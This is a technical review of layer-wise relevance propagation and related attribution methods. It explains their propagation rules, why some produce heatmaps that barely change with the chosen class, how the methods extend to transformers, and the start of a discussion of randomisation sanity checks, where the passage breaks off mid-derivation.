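# Limits of layer-wise relevance propagation and related attribution methods: class insensitivity, missing negative evidence and failure on linear data

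## What do layer-wise relevance propagation and related methods compute?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It is one of the attribution methods, which score each input feature for its part in one output of a model. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP takes the score that the network gave to a class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Colouring each pixel by its share produces a heatmap, usually with red for support and blue for opposition.

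People use heatmaps mainly to check whether a model reaches its answers for acceptable reasons. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture. Accuracy figures rarely reveal such a shortcut, but it is obvious in a heatmap that marks the tag in red.

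*What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) describes LRP as giving, for each possible class separately, a value that shows whether a part of the input supports the class, counts against it or is irrelevant to it. Critics have disputed every part of that description. Some versions of LRP produce nearly the same heatmap whichever class the user asks about. Heatmaps often leave out evidence against a class, as well as support for a class that comes from something missing in the image. LRP can also assign relevance to a variable with no statistical link to the target, even in a linear model with two inputs. The arithmetic of the backward pass shows where these complaints come from.

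### The network and its gradient

The networks in question consist of layers of neurons. Neuron $k$ takes the activations $a_j$ of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{jk}$, adds a constant $b_k$ (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \max(0, z_k).$$

The second step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Convolutional networks, long the usual kind for images, often also contain max-pooling steps, which keep only the largest activation in each small group. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

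LRP normally explains the logit rather than the probability, and this choice can change the explanation. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) note in *Not Just a Black Box* that an input that raises every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. An explanation of the logit counts that input as evidence for every class, whereas an explanation of the probability would assign it no relevance.

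The gradient of a logit is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input. Each derivative measures how fast the logit changes as that input increases. Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule, working from the logit back to the inputs. It multiplies by the weights, passes a value back through a ReLU only if the neuron was active, and at a max-pooling step passes the whole value to the neuron with the largest activation.

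A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, not how much each input contributes to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model of someone's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the sums are. But if the person puts 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the final capital and the second only 100. Gradient times input gives these figures by multiplying each derivative by its input, and the method works the same way for any network. Samek and colleagues treat the products as a sound explanation of a linear model because they add up to the output apart from the bias, depend on the particular input, and have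 meaningful signs. LRP is an attempt to keep those properties in a deep network.

### How LRP divides relevance

The literature calls LRP a local method, and the word covers two different things. An LRP explanation concerns one input, so the heatmap for one photograph of a rooster contains no general statement about roosters. The computation is also local, because LRP divides the relevance of each neuron among that neuron's own inputs, with a formula that uses only their activations and weights. Integrated Gradients, a method described below, explains one input too but divides nothing neuron by neuron. (Ancona and colleagues have yet another usage, in which "local" describes the bare gradient as opposed to gradient times input.)

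LRP begins after an ordinary forward pass. The user picks a class, and LRP sets the relevance of that class's output neuron to its logit and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. Each neuron $k$ then sends a share $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ of its relevance to each of its inputs $j$. The shares that leave a neuron add up to its relevance, and the relevance of a lower neuron is the sum of the shares that reach it:

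$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}.$$

The step repeats until it reaches the pixels, where the relevance scores of a pixel's three colour values are usually combined into one. Max-pooling steps need a separate rule. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) follows the original LRP paper and assigns all relevance to the most active neuron in the pool.

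Together, the two equations imply that relevance is conserved, meaning that the relevance in each layer sums to the logit. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares this to electric current, which splits at a junction without loss. In practice, conservation is only approximate because biases absorb some of the relevance before it reaches the pixels.

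Conservation fixes the total relevance but not each input's share. The propagation rule sets the shares, and there are several such rules. A single neuron with two inputs is enough to show how they differ. The inputs have activations 3 and 1 and weights +1 and −1, and there is no bias. The neuron's output is 3 − 1 = 2, and we assume its relevance is also 2. In the table, $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of input $j$ to neuron $k$, the superscripts + and − keep only the positive or only the negative part, and a bias counts as one more input with activation 1.

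| Rule | Share of $R_k$ that input $j$ receives | Result for the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | $\dfrac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}}$ | (+3, −1) |
| Epsilon | $\dfrac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\sum_i z_{ik})}$ | (+2.4, −0.8) for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
| Gamma | $\dfrac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}$ | (+2.4, −0.4) for $\gamma = 1$ |
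| Alpha-beta, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ | $\alpha\dfrac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+} - \beta\dfrac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-}$ | (+4, −2) for $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$ |
| Z-plus | $\dfrac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+}$ | (+2, 0) |

LRP-0 (also called the z-rule or LRP-z) divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become enormous. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator. The constant absorbs some relevance, so in the example only 1.6 of the original 2 is passed on.

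The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. As $\gamma$ grows, the negative share shrinks; at $\gamma = 9$, the example gives about +2.07 and −0.07. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the rule becomes the z-plus rule, which drops negative contributions. The z-plus rule is also called LRP-alpha1-beta0 because it is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

The alpha-beta rule normalises the negative contributions by their own total, so the negative inputs together receive $-\beta R_k$ however weak they are. If the second weight in the example changes from −1 to −0.1 and the relevance is set to the new output of 2.9, LRP-0 gives the second input −0.1, while alpha2-beta1 gives it −2.9. Blue in such a heatmap does mark inputs that lowered a neuron's activation, but its strength is a poor measure of how much they lowered it.

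Every rule in the table except the epsilon rule distributes exactly 2. These rules all satisfy conservation, although one treats the second input as irrelevant and another gives it a negative score as large as the neuron's whole output. The "flat" rule, which some practitioners use to coarsen a heatmap, would also satisfy conservation. It splits relevance equally, which here gives (+1, +1), so the input that lowered the output receives positive relevance. Conservation alone therefore can't determine which rule to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the conservation rule among the modelling choices that a study should report, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

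Most practitioners use a composite rule, which applies different propagation rules in different layers of the same network. Samek and colleagues use LRP-0 at the very top of a network, epsilon in the fully connected layers just below, and gamma or alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. The pixel layer has special rules, one of which accounts for the range of possible pixel values. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* follows the same pattern, with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the classification layer and alpha-beta below it.

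Samek and colleagues give a practical reason for the switch. In a network with many convolutional layers, it is hard to determine the positive or negative effect of an individual pixel, so they prefer to score groups of pixels together, which they do by favoring positive contributions. Montavon and colleagues had gone further in their 2017 tutorial, recommending z-plus as the default for hidden layers and alpha2-beta1 for users who need negative relevance or find the heatmaps too diffuse. They based this partly on results from particular networks, since alpha2-beta1 did well on CaffeNet and alpha1-beta0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. "LRP" is thus a name for a set of rather different calculations, and a criticism that invalidates one of them may not apply to another.

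### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

In the one-neuron example, the gradient is (+1, −1) and the input is (3, 1), so their product is (+3, −1), which is also the LRP-0 result. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, and Shrikumar and colleagues both proved that gradient times input equals LRP-0 in every network built from ReLU and max-pooling.

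The proof works downwards from the output. Write $f$ for the logit, and suppose that in some layer the relevance of every neuron equals its activation times the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation, $R_k = a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. At the output this is true, because the relevance there is the logit itself and the derivative is 1. For a neuron $j$ one layer lower, LRP-0 gives

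$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

If neuron $k$ is active, then $a_k = z_k$ and the two cancel. If it is inactive, its relevance and the gradient through it are both zero. $R_j$ is therefore $a_j$ times the sum of $w_{jk}\,\partial f/\partial a_k$ over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is $\partial f/\partial a_j$, so $R_j = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$. The same argument applies to the next layer down. It also holds for max-pooling, provided LRP sends all relevance to the neuron with the largest activation, as the gradient does.

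The equality requires the bias in the denominator and an $\varepsilon$ of zero, and it also depends on the ReLU. Ancona and colleagues show that epsilon-LRP always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the slope $f'(z)$ of each neuron's nonlinearity $f$ (not the logit). For an active ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so its ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. In their experiments, the attributions for sigmoid networks were concentrated on a few features.

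For ReLU networks, LRP-0 therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as the gradient. It follows the function that the network computes at a given input, but its heatmaps are noisy because the gradient of a deep network can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a problem called gradient shattering. The gamma and z-plus rules give smoother heatmaps because they depart from the gradient. Much of the debate between critics and defenders of LRP is about what these rules lose as a result.

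### The related methods

Like LRP, several other methods replace the usual rules for backpropagating gradients with their own. Researchers call all of them, including LRP, modified backpropagation methods.

Deep Taylor Decomposition derives propagation rules by approximating each neuron's relevance with a first-order Taylor expansion around a reference point. One choice of point yields the z-plus rule, though critics have since disputed the derivation. Ancona and colleagues object that the method assumes an input with no negative evidence and so can only produce positive maps. Excitation Backprop derives the z-plus rule independently of that theory, by treating the backward pass as a random walk from the output to the input. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) confirms that the rules are the same. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes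 back through a ReLU.

DeepLIFT explains the difference between a network's output and its output at a reference input, such as an all-black image. Ancona and colleagues show that it coincides with epsilon-LRP in ReLU networks with no biases and a reference of zero. The reference matters most where the gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output is 0.1 when both inputs are −1, compared with 0.5 at the reference. A ReLU has switched off, so both derivatives are zero and gradient times input assigns zero to both inputs. DeepLIFT divides the drop of 0.4 between them, assigning about −0.13 to one and −0.27 to the other.

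Integrated Gradients uses the unmodified gradient. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the actual input, a property similar to conservation in layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Transformers and present uses

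LRP has been extended well beyond image classifiers. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* lists versions for recurrent networks, support vector machines and k-means clustering. The most consequential extension is to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Transformers contain three kinds of operation that the rules above do not cover. Attention uses a softmax to set how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the others. Some steps multiply two sets of activations together, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies activations by fixed weights. Other layers rescale activations to a standard size.

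*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives separate rules for softmaxes, products of activations and rescaling layers. A softmax over $N$ numbers outputs $1/N$ for each of them even when they are all zero, so part of its output can't be attributed to any input. AttnLRP therefore approximates the softmax by a linear function at the actual input and assigns some relevance to the constant term. When two activations are multiplied, each receives half of the product's relevance. Rescaling layers pass relevance through unchanged, because the same kind of linear approximation would assign about 99% of it to the constant term. The other layers use the epsilon rule, with the gamma rule added only in vision transformers, where the noise is worse.

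In tests on LLaMa 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, AttnLRP was more faithful than competing methods, meaning that changing the features it scored highest or lowest affected the output more closely in line with their scores. It also assigns relevance to hidden neurons. In one case, Achtibat and colleagues switched off a neuron it had identified and activated others, which changed the language model's output from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

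These rules are not settled, and other transformer versions of LRP hold the attention pattern fixed and send no relevance through the softmax. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that existing versions had overlooked the positional encoding, the part of the input that represents token order, and that this omission breaks conservation.

How much the criticisms matter depends on how people use the scores, and those uses have changed. Heatmaps for human inspection are still common, and LRP's developers continue to maintain tools for them. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents packages that compute LRP explanations and search whole datasets of them for patterns. *Playing the Network Backward* lists newer uses of attribution methods in general: correcting models that rely on spurious features, finding the attention heads with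 which a language model retrieves information from its prompt, steering a model's text towards its instructions, and locating the components that carry out a particular task. A person can distrust a strange heatmap, but when an attribution score decides which part of a model to edit, any error in the score carries over into the edit.

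## Why can heatmaps for two different classes look the same?

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, used a photograph of a cat and a dog to test z-plus heatmaps on VGG-16, a convolutional network. They computed one heatmap for the class "Persian cat" and another for "King Charles spaniel". The two heatmaps are almost identical, although one would expect the first to mark the cat and the second to mark the dog. After both were scaled to run from 0 to 1, their difference had an L1 norm (a measure of absolute pixel differences) of only 0.000371.

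Class insensitivity means that the heatmap barely changes when the user asks about a different class. The heatmap may still show which parts of the photograph the network responded to, but it can't show why one class scored higher than the other, which is usually what the user wants to know.

### The first diagnosis

Two years earlier, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had found the same problem in AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. They used the z-plus rule in every layer except the first, where they used a special rule for pixel values. For each image, they made heatmaps for the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top 100, and all four heatmaps were nearly the same.

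Gu and colleagues concluded that the same neurons receive relevance whichever class the user picks, so the same pixels light up. Relevance reaches only active neurons and, in each max-pooling group, the neuron with the largest activation. The forward pass records these neurons in ReLU masks and pooling switches, which depend on the image and not on the chosen class. Gu and colleagues had first checked whether the higher-order terms that Deep Taylor Decomposition leaves out carried the class information, but they proved that including those terms leads to the same rules under the theory's own assumptions.

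Two heatmaps can cover the same pixels and still differ completely in how much relevance each pixel gets. So the fact that roughly the same neurons receive relevance for both classes doesn't explain why their heatmaps look the same. LRP-0, which equals gradient times input, is a counterexample. Its gradient passes through exactly the same masks and switches, yet Sixt and colleagues found that its heatmaps do change with the class, so they rejected this explanation. The relevant difference is that z-plus, unlike LRP-0, has no negative shares.

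### How non-negative shares remove the class

Z-plus turns each layer $l$ into a matrix $Z_l$ of non-negative numbers. Each column belongs to one neuron in the layer above and lists the fractions of its relevance that it sends to the neurons below. If we ignore biases, every column adds up to 1. Passing relevance down one layer means multiplying by this matrix, so the heatmap for class $c$ in a network with $n$ layers is

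$$R^{(c)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v^{(c)},$$

where $v^{(c)}$ contains the logit of class $c$ and zeros for all other classes. The image and the weights determine the matrices, so they are the same for every class, and only $v^{(c)}$ differs. Two classes will have similar heatmaps if the product of the matrices turns different starting vectors into similar results.

In the extreme case the product has rank 1, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector $u$. We can then write it as $u\gamma^\top$, where $\gamma$ lists the multiples, and

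$$(u\gamma^\top)\,v = (\gamma^\top v)\,u.$$

The factor $\gamma^\top v$ is a single number, so the choice of class can change the heatmap's strength or sign, but the pattern is always $u$. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the difference in strength.

Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1 as more matrices are added, provided that the matrices stay bounded, none has a column of zeros, and the sequence approaches a limit. The limit must also have no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero entry in the same row. In a network, this means that two neurons send relevance to none of the same inputs. Mathematicians had already proved a similar result for square matrices, but a network's matrices are usually not square because its layers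 differ in size.

The proof can be pictured geometrically. If we draw the columns of $Z_1$ as arrows from the origin, their non-negative combinations fill a cone. Each column of $Z_1Z_2$ is such a combination, so it lies inside this cone, and the columns of $Z_1Z_2$ together span a cone that is no wider. Multiplying by further matrices cannot widen it either. In conference slides, Sixt and colleagues draw the cone for six layers, and by the sixth it is very narrow.

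To make this exact, let $s_n$ be the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns of the product of the first $n$ matrices. Scale those columns to length 1 and call them $u_i$. Two columns of the next product are then combinations of the $u_i$ with non-negative weights $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, u_i^\top u_j}{\left\lVert\sum_i a_i u_i\right\rVert\,\left\lVert\sum_j b_j u_j\right\rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, s_n}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_j b_j\right)} = s_n.$$

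The inequality holds because each $u_i^\top u_j$ is at least $s_n$, and because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. So $s_n$ never decreases, and since it can't exceed 1, it must approach a limit. The rest of the proof shows that, except for the forms the conditions exclude, a limit below 1 would make $s_n$ keep growing by a factor that stays above 1, which is impossible. The widest angle therefore shrinks to zero, and all columns end up on the same line.

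This requires non-negative weights, because a negative weight can make a combination of two arrows point outside the cone between them. The order of the matrices also matters, because the cone starts with the layer nearest the pixels and the layers nearest the output come last. The final layer, which distinguishes the classes, can therefore determine the direction only within a cone that the earlier layers have narrowed.

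Excitation Backprop is based on a random walk that starts at the class. If the walk's paths mix well, the starting point affects the walk's position less with each step, so heatmaps for different classes can look the same.

The theorem concerns an infinite product, but a real network has perhaps 16 or 50 layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. With positive matrices, the columns of the product aligned exponentially fast. After seven multiplications they were identical to within the computer's numerical precision, and setting half the entries to zero slowed this only a little.

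### An example with two inputs

The effect is easy to see in a network with two neurons in every layer. Suppose that each layer divides relevance according to the first of these matrices:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -0.6 \\ -0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $P$ are non-negative and each column adds up to 1, as under the z-plus rule. Each column of $Q$ also adds up to 1, so $Q$ conserves relevance too, but some of its entries are negative. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and class B with all of it on the second, and both logits are 1.

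| Layers passed | Class A with $P$ | Class B with $P$ | Class A with $Q$ | Class B with $Q$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1.4, −0.4) | (−0.6, 1.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | (2.2, −1.2) | (−1.8, 2.8) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | (3.8, −2.8) | (−4.2, 5.2) |
| 4 | (0.5749, 0.4251) | (0.5668, 0.4332) | (7, −6) | (−9, 10) |

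With $P$, the difference between the two classes in the first neuron's share is 0.3 after one layer, 0.09 after two, and $0.3^4 = 0.0081$ after four. Both classes approach (4/7, 3/7), which depends only on the matrix. If the top row of the matrix is $(p, q)$, each layer changes a first share of $x$ to $q + (p-q)x$, so it multiplies the difference between two classes by $p - q$. When all entries lie between 0 and 1, $|p - q|$ is at most 1. It equals 1 only if each neuron sends all its relevance to a different neuron below. The columns are then orthogonal, which the theorem excludes.

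For $Q$ the factor is $1.4 - (-0.6) = 2$, so the difference doubles at each layer and reaches 16 after four. The class is easy to read from the result, since the first input supports class A and counts against class B. But $Q$ also doubles any other difference. If rounding or some other disturbance moves 0.01 of relevance from one neuron to the other at the top, the result four layers down is off by 0.16. With $P$ the same disturbance shrinks to about 0.00008. So the noise in signed heatmaps and the smoothness of z-plus heatmaps are closely linked to how much class information each keeps.

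The two results for $Q$ also point in nearly opposite directions, because repeatedly applying the same matrix eventually pushes vectors toward one direction or its opposite. A real network has a different matrix in each layer. A heatmap of absolute values would hide most of the difference between (7, −6) and (−9, 10), which is clear from the signs.

Class information can be lost even when some shares are negative. A matrix with columns (1.1, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) has a negative entry, but it still halves the difference between classes at each layer. This matters for the alpha-beta rule, which many people choose because it shows negative relevance.

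### Which methods converge in practice

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50, and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers. In a dense layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. They trained the small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The other two classify images from the large ImageNet collection. All results come from 200 validation images.

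Their most direct test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen logit, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. One group of methods scored very close to 1, so their heatmaps hardly changed with the logit being explained. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Even these heatmaps have a good deal in common, perhaps because the masks and switches that Gu and colleagues pointed to are the same for every class.

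The second test, cosine similarity convergence, shows where in the network the information disappears. It starts from two random relevance vectors at a chosen layer, rather than a class, passes both down in the usual way, and measures the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. If the cosine approaches 1, the layers in between have removed the difference between the two vectors. Sixt and colleagues used five random vectors per image, for a total of 1,000 backward passes, and reported medians.

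| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Z-plus, including Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop | Converges, among the fastest |
| Alpha2-beta1 | Converges |
| Alpha5-beta4 | Converges considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| PatternNet | Converges, among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Converges more slowly, but still exponentially |
| Guided Backpropagation, Deconv, RectGrad | Converge |
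| LRP-0 | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, with the lowest for alpha5-beta4 on VGG-16. This doesn't require a deep network, since the median for z-plus was above 0.999999 in the small six-layer network. Tests that randomise the network's weights also separated LRP-0 and DeepLIFT from the other methods.

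The result for alpha2-beta1 matters most to users of LRP, because the theorem doesn't cover this rule. Its matrices contain negative entries, but these were too weak to stop the convergence, so a blue area in an alpha2-beta1 heatmap doesn't show that the heatmap depends on the class. In simulations, random matrices still converged when the weight on their negative part was small enough. Sixt and colleagues therefore tried alpha5-beta4, a much more extreme setting than people normally use. It preserved more information on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisier.

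The remaining methods converge for other reasons. PatternNet replaces each neuron's weights with a pattern estimated from the data, to recover the part of the input that carries the signal. The calculation multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which pulls every pattern towards the direction in which those inputs vary most. The patterns within a layer therefore resemble one another. PatternAttribution multiplies these patterns by the original weights. Sixt and colleagues measured its convergence on a single set of patterns but did not prove it. Guided Backpropagation, Deconv and RectGrad discard negative values (or, for RectGrad, the smallest values) during the backward pass. That step isn't a matrix multiplication, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the measured effect is similar.

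DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. It keeps separate positive and negative scores for each neuron. At a linear layer, a positive weight keeps the sign of the relevance it passes on, and a negative weight reverses it. To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues built a version in which positive weights handled only positive relevance and negative weights only negative relevance. Without the mixing, the method converged about as fast as z-plus. This is good evidence for their explanation, because changing one step of a working method produced the predicted failure.

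LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients don't have this convergence problem because they follow the gradient. Occlusion avoids it too, because it only covers parts of the image and observes the output, without a backward pass. These methods may have other faults.

A cosine of 0.99 still allows small differences between classes. The cat and dog heatmaps differed slightly, and contrastive methods subtract one heatmap from another to bring out such differences. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not remove the underlying convergence.

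### Why convolution makes the convergence partly local

In a dense layer, most pairs of neurons share inputs, so the condition that no two columns are orthogonal is not a problem. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input only from a small patch, so two distant neurons share no inputs and their columns are orthogonal.

The clearest case is a 1×1 convolution, in which each neuron combines only the channels at a single position (the features the layer below computed there), so relevance never moves from one position to another. A chain of such layers can make the pattern across channels the same for every class, but it can't change how much relevance each position has. If the layers above assign more relevance to the cat for one class and to the dog for another, that difference remains.

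Most convolutions use overlapping 3×3 patches, so relevance spreads sideways and gradually links neighbouring positions, although more slowly than in dense layers. For this reason, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine separately at each position in convolutional layers. Their results for those layers show that the pattern at each position becomes the same for every class, but they don't by themselves show that the balance between positions does too.

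How much of the image this affects depends on the architecture. VGG-16 has three dense layers at the top, and under a pure z-plus rule they remove most of the class information before relevance reaches the convolutions, so the cat and the dog each received nearly the same relevance for both classes. With LRP-0 in the dense layers and alpha-beta below, the class could still change how strongly each region was highlighted, but the details within each region stayed the same. ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, but its last convolutions work on a 7×7 grid, and a few 3×3 convolutions connect nearly all of it. The averaging step above them also sends the same relevance vector to every position. As a result, the heatmaps converged across the whole image even with LRP-0 in the dense layer.

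### Why images with one object hid the problem

Many people used these methods before 2020, and several noticed that the heatmaps depended little on the class. But the problem was easy to miss because the standard datasets, MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, mostly have one class of object per image. If a photograph contains only a dog, a heatmap that marks whatever object is present will mark the dog, as a correct "dog" heatmap would. The user has little reason to ask for the "cat" heatmap of the same picture. And if a heatmap looks odd, the user can blame the network, since nobody knows what the correct heatmap would be.

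Class insensitivity may matter less in some applications. Sixt and colleagues discuss a study that used z-plus to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They suggest that low-level features are enough for this task, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. This is plausible, but then the heatmap is useful only if the scan contains nothing else that the early layers respond to strongly.

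Images with several classes make a better test. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, put four images from different classes into a 2×2 grid. They used only images that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and measured how much of the positive relevance for a class fell in the correct quarter. A heatmap that stays the same for every class can't score well on all four classes, and a uniform heatmap scores 25%. A mixed version of LRP, with the epsilon rule in the dense layers and the z-plus rule only in the convolutional layers, did well on VGG19 and ResNet152.

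When Rao and colleagues applied the gradient-based methods to the pixels in the same test, positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct quarter as inside it. These methods included gradient times input, which is the same as LRP-0 on VGG19. So a heatmap can change a great deal with the class and still fail to highlight the right object. Gradient times input did locate the objects well at the last convolutional layer, where there is less of the network to trace back through.

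The grid test can count a correct heatmap as wrong. Two breeds of dog share low-level features, so the picture of one may raise the score for the other. If it does, relevance in the wrong quarter correctly describes the network.

### Later measurements and newer networks

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were already old designs when Sixt and colleagues tested them. Later measurements confirm the result for VGG-16, but there is much less evidence for newer networks.

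In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) compared VGG-16's heatmaps for the highest-scoring class and the runner-up on 50 photographs, ranking the pixels in each heatmap by absolute relevance. The rank correlation was 0.76 for LRP-0, 1.00 for z-plus, and 1.00 for a variant of alpha2-beta1 that conserves relevance even where a neuron has inputs of only one sign. Ranking by absolute value ignores differences of sign, so it may miss some class information in signed heatmaps. The runner-up is also often a similar class, for which similar heatmaps would be reasonable. Neither point explains why z-plus gives practically the same ranking for both classes when LRP-0 does not.

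Gibaru and Nyiri also ran a faithfulness test on 200 photographs. They blurred patches of each image in order of relevance, from highest to lowest and then from lowest to highest, and compared the effects on the network's output. Z-plus and the signed variant scored 0.431, LRP-0 scored 0.053, and a random heatmap scored about zero. The two rules with the best scores were insensitive to the class. This can happen because blurring the main object usually lowers the score of the predicted class, so a heatmap that always marks the main object can do well without containing anything specific to that class.

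Their work also covers ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, but they compare classes only for VGG-16. Repeating the 2020 experiments on many vision transformers would require new LRP rules. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, point out that classic LRP doesn't run on Swin, PVT, MaxViT or EfficientViT, which combine attention with steps such as merging neighbouring patches. When they extended an existing transformer version of LRP to such networks in the simplest way, relevance sometimes fell to exactly zero deep in the network and sometimes grew several times over. The resulting heatmaps still located objects well, so a user wouldn't have noticed the problem by looking at them.

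*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) comes closest to testing class sensitivity in transformers. It compares heatmaps for the predicted class and its strongest competitor in four sizes of vision transformer, using 800 images at a time. On the paper's scale, 0 appears to mean that both heatmaps rank the image patches identically, and 0.5 that the rankings are unrelated. The printed formula can't produce a value of 0, but the results fit $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, scored 0.000, as expected, because its calculation doesn't use the class. A method by Chefer and colleagues that combines relevance propagation with attention gradients scored between 0.024 and 0.097. If $(1-\rho)/2$ is the right formula, those scores correspond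 to rank correlations of about 0.81 to 0.95.

Jo and colleagues propose a method that uses gradients to favour patches that matter for the chosen class. It scored between 0.25 and 0.39, with its highest scores on the smallest network. On that network, it also did worst of the five methods when they removed or restored patches in order of importance. As in the grid test, heatmaps that differed more between classes were not necessarily more accurate.

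These figures don't show that the theorem explains what happens in transformers, because it requires non-negative matrices and transformer rules such as AttnLRP keep negative contributions in most layers. Heatmaps can also look alike because the backward pass starts from similar relevance values. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applied LRP to DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, to explain classifications in terms of individual training examples. The heatmaps for different examples were often very similar, apart from their sign, because the network represented the examples by vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, and these vectors set the relevance at the start of the backward pass. Even a rule that lost no information during the backward pass would have produced similar heatmaps.

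## Do randomisation tests show that heatmaps ignore the model?

A randomisation test keeps the image and the class but replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. If the heatmap doesn't change, it can't depend on what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Starting from the top layer, they randomised one more layer at each step until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original, using SSIM and other similarity measures. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest, and trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

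Some methods barely reacted, above all Guided Backpropagation, while the plain gradient did much better. Adebayo and colleagues compared the unresponsive heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using any model. They showed how a network can produce such a picture with a single random filter. Suppose that the network slides a 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results to give an output $f$. The derivative for the pixel $x_{ij}$ is then

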